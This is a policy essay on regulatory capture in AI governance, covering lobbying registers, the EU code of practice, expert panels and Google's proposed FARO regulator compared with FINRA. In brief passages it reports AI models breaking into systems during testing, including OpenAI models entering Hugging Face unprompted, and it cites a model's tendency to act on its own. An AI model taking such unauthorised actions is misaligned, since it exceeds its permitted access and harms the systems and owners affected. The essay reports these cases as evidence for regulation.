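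The guidelines tell governments to make companies report their production, revenue, lobbying and political gifts, and to penalise false reports. A government could likewise demand an AI developer's test results without giving it a seat on a committee. But officials can only demand information they know to ask for. Before July 2026 no official could have asked Anthropic about its models' break-ins, because Anthropic had not noticed them. Excluding developers would also deprive officials of the engineers' judgement about which test results matter, which is harder to report on a form.

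Few governments follow the guidelines closely. Fooks, Smith and colleagues, in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 24 of the 34 specific recommendations in 155 countries and found that governments had acted on 16 percent of them. Two-thirds of the governments had told WHO they were taking measures under the article. The researchers counted partial action, which raises the figure, but they worked mainly from documents and may have missed unwritten practices. New restrictions usually applied only to health ministries, so companies could still lobby the ministries that collect tobacco taxes.

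It is also unclear how much excluding companies from policymaking achieves. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, a comparison of 30 countries, found weaker tobacco control where the industry interfered more. The comparison does not establish that interference weakened control, because a government that cares little about smoking might both welcome the industry and neglect controls. Companies also find new ways to reach policymakers. *Tobacco Industry Engagement in the House of Commons* describes how investment in e-cigarettes could give tobacco companies a reason to talk to policymakers again. AI developers already have a reason to talk to government, since they sell to many departments.

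### Balanced committees and public registers

Company representatives can sit on US federal advisory committees, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires each committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented. Committees must generally meet in public and release their papers. However, the act does not define balance, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the requirement. The act also covers only groups, so an official can avoid it by meeting executives one at a time.

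In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined how financial ties were related to the votes of the Food and Drug Administration's advisers on new drugs between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for members without such ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. That last result may not carry over to AI, because competing developers can share an interest in a weak rule, while competing drug makers do not share an interest in one company's drug.

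A balanced committee also needs critics who understand the subject and can afford to attend. In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Carpenter and Moss, Daniel Schwarcz describes how American insurance regulators support consumer representatives so that they can take part in rule-making. An AI committee could do the same for consumer groups or open-source developers. The public would pay, but the amount would be very small compared with what the companies spend on lobbying.

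Lobbying registers cost less than any of these procedures and exclude nobody, but they reveal little. American registers do not show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. In the EU, senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, so a reader can learn that OpenAI came to talk about the AI Act but not what it asked for. TIME found out what OpenAI asked for only by requesting the documents. A register that made companies file every amendment they proposed would be much more useful, because researchers could compare the requests with the final law.

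### Independent chairs and the EU code of practice

The EU had outsiders write its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with developers taking part. Developers can follow the code to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. In September 2024 the European Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, and invited almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. The chairs published three drafts, and the final code appeared in July 2025, more than two months late.

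Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, accused the largest developers of weakening the code. Developers had attended separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had far less chance to speak. The drafts give the accusation some support. The second draft required every developer of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks they might consider.

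The drafts do not show who caused the change, because the chairs could have decided that other parts of the AI Act dealt with discrimination better. The final code also still placed burdens on developers. Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Critics could make their case only because the chairs had published each version, which is an advantage over private drafting. Nobody outside a few congressional offices would have seen Anthropic's draft without a leak.

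### Expert panels and government laboratories

The AI Act also set up a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests. They can formally alert the Commission if they think a model poses a systemic risk. The independence rule excludes anyone working at a frontier developer, so the panel may have no one who has trained a recent model.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is written independently. It summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what dangers it poses, but does not recommend policies. Regulators and analysts can therefore use it to check a developer's claims about risks, though it is poorly suited to checking claims about remedies.

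A government can reduce its dependence on all these advisers by hiring technical staff. Nolan McCarty argues in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that officials who lack expertise in a complex industry they regulate have little choice but to rely on the industry's expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute both employ researchers who test models. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so a team of 100 would cost about $100 million a year, excluding computing power.

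Money does not solve the whole problem, because most people with the right experience got it at a developer. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute when it began, and Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had both worked at OpenAI. James Kwak, another contributor to the Carpenter and Moss volume, describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they admire its people and move in the same circles. This can happen even to regulators who have sold their shares. Hiring people from several backgrounds might help, though they would still be friendly with their former colleagues.

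### A sequence for assessing one proposal

All these procedures concern who gets to influence a rule. A legislator or analyst who already has a developer's proposal can evaluate it in seven steps.

1. Separate the risk claim from the remedy claim.
2. Look for people who support each claim and would not profit from it.
3. Go through the clauses and name who gains from each.
4. Compare the proposal with its strongest rival, as well as with the present situation.
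5. Compare the published text with private drafts and with what the company's executives say elsewhere.
6. Ask for evidence that a similar arrangement has worked.
7. Ask which costly terms the proposer would accept.

The first two steps can make the rest unnecessary. For instance, if nobody without a stake believes the danger is real, the details of the remedy hardly matter.

### Google's proposed regulator

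In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. (Pielemeier and colleagues call it the Federal AI Regulation Organization.) Developers would fund this private body and be bound by its rules. A federal agency, perhaps the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department, would supervise it. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Any company that had developed a frontier model would be a member. A model would count as frontier if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, until the government or the FARO replaced this threshold with a test of what models can do.

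Each developer would publish its own safety framework, setting out levels of risk and the safeguards for each. An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a "materially new frontier model", the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model appropriately. Once the FARO had agreed on technical standards, auditors could check models against those instead.

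The idea quickly found powerful supporters. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Three days later, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

#### The two claims and who supports them

Google claims that the most advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The incidents of July 2026 support the claim about cyberattacks, but they also point to a danger that Google's proposal mostly leaves out. During a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. A capability standard limited to weapons and cyberattacks might miss a model's tendency to act on its own, and an attestation at release would come too late to prevent an accident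 in testing.

Google claims that a private body would regulate frontier AI better than a government agency could, because it could pay market salaries and write rules faster. Thomas, who has worked at the White House budget office and now writes on AI governance, had proposed a similar body in April. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency those advantages, but argues that in practice it has given them only to self-regulatory bodies. He adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss a private board. His support counts for more than Google's, although he is attached to the idea because he proposed it himself.

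The praise from other companies counts for less. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, but their companies would help govern the new body. David Sacks thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly, but anyone hoping for light regulation would likewise prefer it. Some outside writers accept only part of the idea. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts self-regulation as only part of AI policy. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want a federal law that gives civil society a voice.

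#### Who gains from each clause

| Clause in Google's proposal | Who gains | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and independent directors share the board, with no stated majority | Member developers | An independent majority, fixed by law |
| Developers write their own frameworks | Developers that already have one, including Google | Government sets minimum contents |
| Developers attest before release | Any developer in a hurry | The model must first pass outside tests |
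| Auditors see a predefined set of documents, such as model cards | Developers whose problems are recorded elsewhere | Auditors choose what to inspect |
| Developers can respond to findings before the report is final | Audited developers | The original finding stays in the report |
| Audit reports go only to the FARO | Audited developers, and the public where details would help attackers | A public summary without those details |
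| Other countries automatically accept models the FARO has verified | Developers that sell worldwide | Each country keeps the right to check |
| No new regulatory regime for AI below the frontier | Companies with large consumer products | Duties that depend on the harm |

There are good reasons for several of these clauses. A report explaining how to get round a model's safeguards should not be public, and a developer that can fix a fault before the report is final has a reason to fix it quickly. But nearly every choice is the one that would burden Google least. A model card, for example, is the developer's own summary, so an auditor who saw little else would mostly be checking Google's claims against information Google had chosen to provide.

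A critique in Tech Policy Press raises a separate objection to the last clause, arguing that by dividing AI into frontier models and everything else, Google is helping to decide which harms count as AI problems. Google does ask for some rules on everyday AI, including protections for children who use chatbots. It also wants Congress to require watermarks "like SynthID", which Google developed. Watermarks may well be useful, but Google already meets this requirement.

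#### The rival proposals and Google's other statements

Google's proposal looks better compared with current practice than with rival proposals. ARI (2026) complains that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases without specifying its criteria, and Thomas describes how the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5 and later lifted the restriction. Published standards would be fairer to developers and probably safer for the public.

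ARI's blueprint keeps the safety frameworks but would hold each one to minimum federal standards. This would fix the largest flaw in Google's plan, that a developer with a weak framework could still pass its audit. The FRONTIER Act goes further by letting the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model. Its licensed verifiers would also be private organisations that could pay market salaries, so Google's argument about pay does not favour the FARO over the act. Google does not explain what would happen if a developer's attestation were false. Thomas, who likes the regulatory model, calls enforcement the least developed part of all such proposals.

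Google's statements also differ from one another. The paper lists annual audits among the elements that a meaningful policy should include. But Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the plan's audits as "voluntary". Walker is Google's president of global affairs, so a legislator would do well to ask which version the company wants.

Hassabis asked for more than either. The body he proposed would vet models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*), and a board of independent technical experts would review the models (Claims Journal, 2026). He made the proposal in a personal essay three weeks after Google's paper appeared, so the company may have moved towards his view or may not share it. Congress could find out by asking for whatever Google sent the Treasury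 while Bessent's plan was being developed.

#### The record of FINRA

Both Google and Hassabis point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes binding rules, inspects its members and punishes violations, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA lets anyone look up a broker's disciplinary record, whereas Google's FARO would keep its audit reports confidential.

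FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows what can go wrong. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had enforced some rules inadequately and that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had exercised undue influence over it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The SEC ordered it to bring in more independent representatives. FINRA says its board now has 12 seats for public members, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive.

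In November 2026, five months after Google held FINRA up as a model, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and it would keep a public majority on its audit committee. The argument has some merit, because owning the market it policed was a large part of the original problem. But brokers still fund FINRA and must still obey it. If the SEC agrees, a safeguard adopted after a scandal will be dropped now that the scandal is old. Congress could guard against the same change at an AI regulator by writing the independent majority into law.

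The SEC has supervised FINRA, but it is hard to judge how well. *Securities Regulation* (2021), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the SEC had no documented procedures for deciding which of FINRA's deficiencies to follow up; the SEC introduced them the next year. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2024) counted 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes begun over three fiscal years, including nine on the openness of its governance. The SEC met two of its three performance goals and could not evaluate the third, because no finding that year was serious enough to count. None of these figures measures whether investors were safer.

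Investors' lawyers think FINRA favours brokers. Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra’s Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026) reports testimony that customers win fewer than 30 percent of its arbitration hearings, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were good. The testimony on unpaid awards is stronger evidence. Customers who won failed to collect about $80 million between 2020 and 2024, or $16 million a year. Advocates estimated that a fund to cover such losses could cost as little as $14 million a year, or $23 for each of the roughly 620,000 registered brokers. The lack of such a cheap remedy suggests that brokers have a lot of influence.

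An AI regulator would probably be more vulnerable to pressure from its members than FINRA is. FINRA's budget of about $1.5 billion comes mostly from some 3,500 firms, an average of around $430,000 each, so it can offend almost any of them without risking much of its income. If five developers shared the cost of a FARO equally, each would provide a fifth of its income. Thomas would instead charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone using it. That would spread the cost more widely, but Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI, are among the largest suppliers.

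#### The case for a different board

The best argument for Google's plan is that an industry sometimes has strong reasons to police itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because another accident at any plant could have closed them all. Its inspectors report confidentially, which encourages operators to be candid. AI developers may be in a similar position, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model would lead to regulation of the rest. However, nuclear operators had a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, and they were not competing to build a more powerful reactor.

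One of the precedents Google lists, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, suggests how to keep the advantages of Google's plan without industry directors. The list also includes weaker precedents, such as the American Medical Association, a voluntary association that lobbies for doctors and does not license them. Congress created the accounting board in 2002, after Enron and other scandals had discredited the profession's self-regulation. Fees fund the board, and it can pay salaries well above the civil service's. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom can be accountants. A similar board for AI would have money and expertise, and developers would have no vote. But it would lose the independence from the president that Thomas values, because a hostile administration could choose its members.

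#### What Google could be asked to accept

Google says that audits of procedure are a temporary measure until technical standards exist. A legislator could test Google's intentions by proposing a law that gives the FARO 18 months to adopt those standards and tells the supervising agency to write them if the FARO fails. A developer that expected the standards to arrive on time would lose almost nothing by agreeing, while one that hoped to keep procedural audits permanently would lose most of what it wanted. Thomas proposes a similar threat for a different reason, to stop a self-regulatory body from writing one set of rules and then doing nothing.

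Public summaries of audits would work similarly, since they would embarrass careless developers more than careful ones. A power to stop releases is a poorer test, because even a careful developer might fear that a hostile government would misuse it. Google's refusal would therefore be hard to interpret.

### Whether safeguards excuse weak rules

Some critics think improving such proposals is a mistake, because independent directors and public consultations make a weak rule look respectable. Campaigners who tracked the EU code made a similar complaint, and WHO takes the same view of voluntary tobacco codes in its guidelines. A company can point to its seat beside a consumer group as proof that everyone had a say, even if the important decisions came earlier.

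To judge when this matters, Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation at all, from weak capture, in which the industry has skewed a rule that still does some good. A weakly captured rule is worth having unless it prevents a better one. Whether the FARO would be worth having depends a good deal on what happens to state law. Google writes that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters of national security, but doesn't say which state powers would end. If California and New York could still enforce their own laws, a feeble FARO would do limited harm. If Congress overrode those laws when it created the FARO, the public would have to rely on audits of frameworks that the developers had written themselves.
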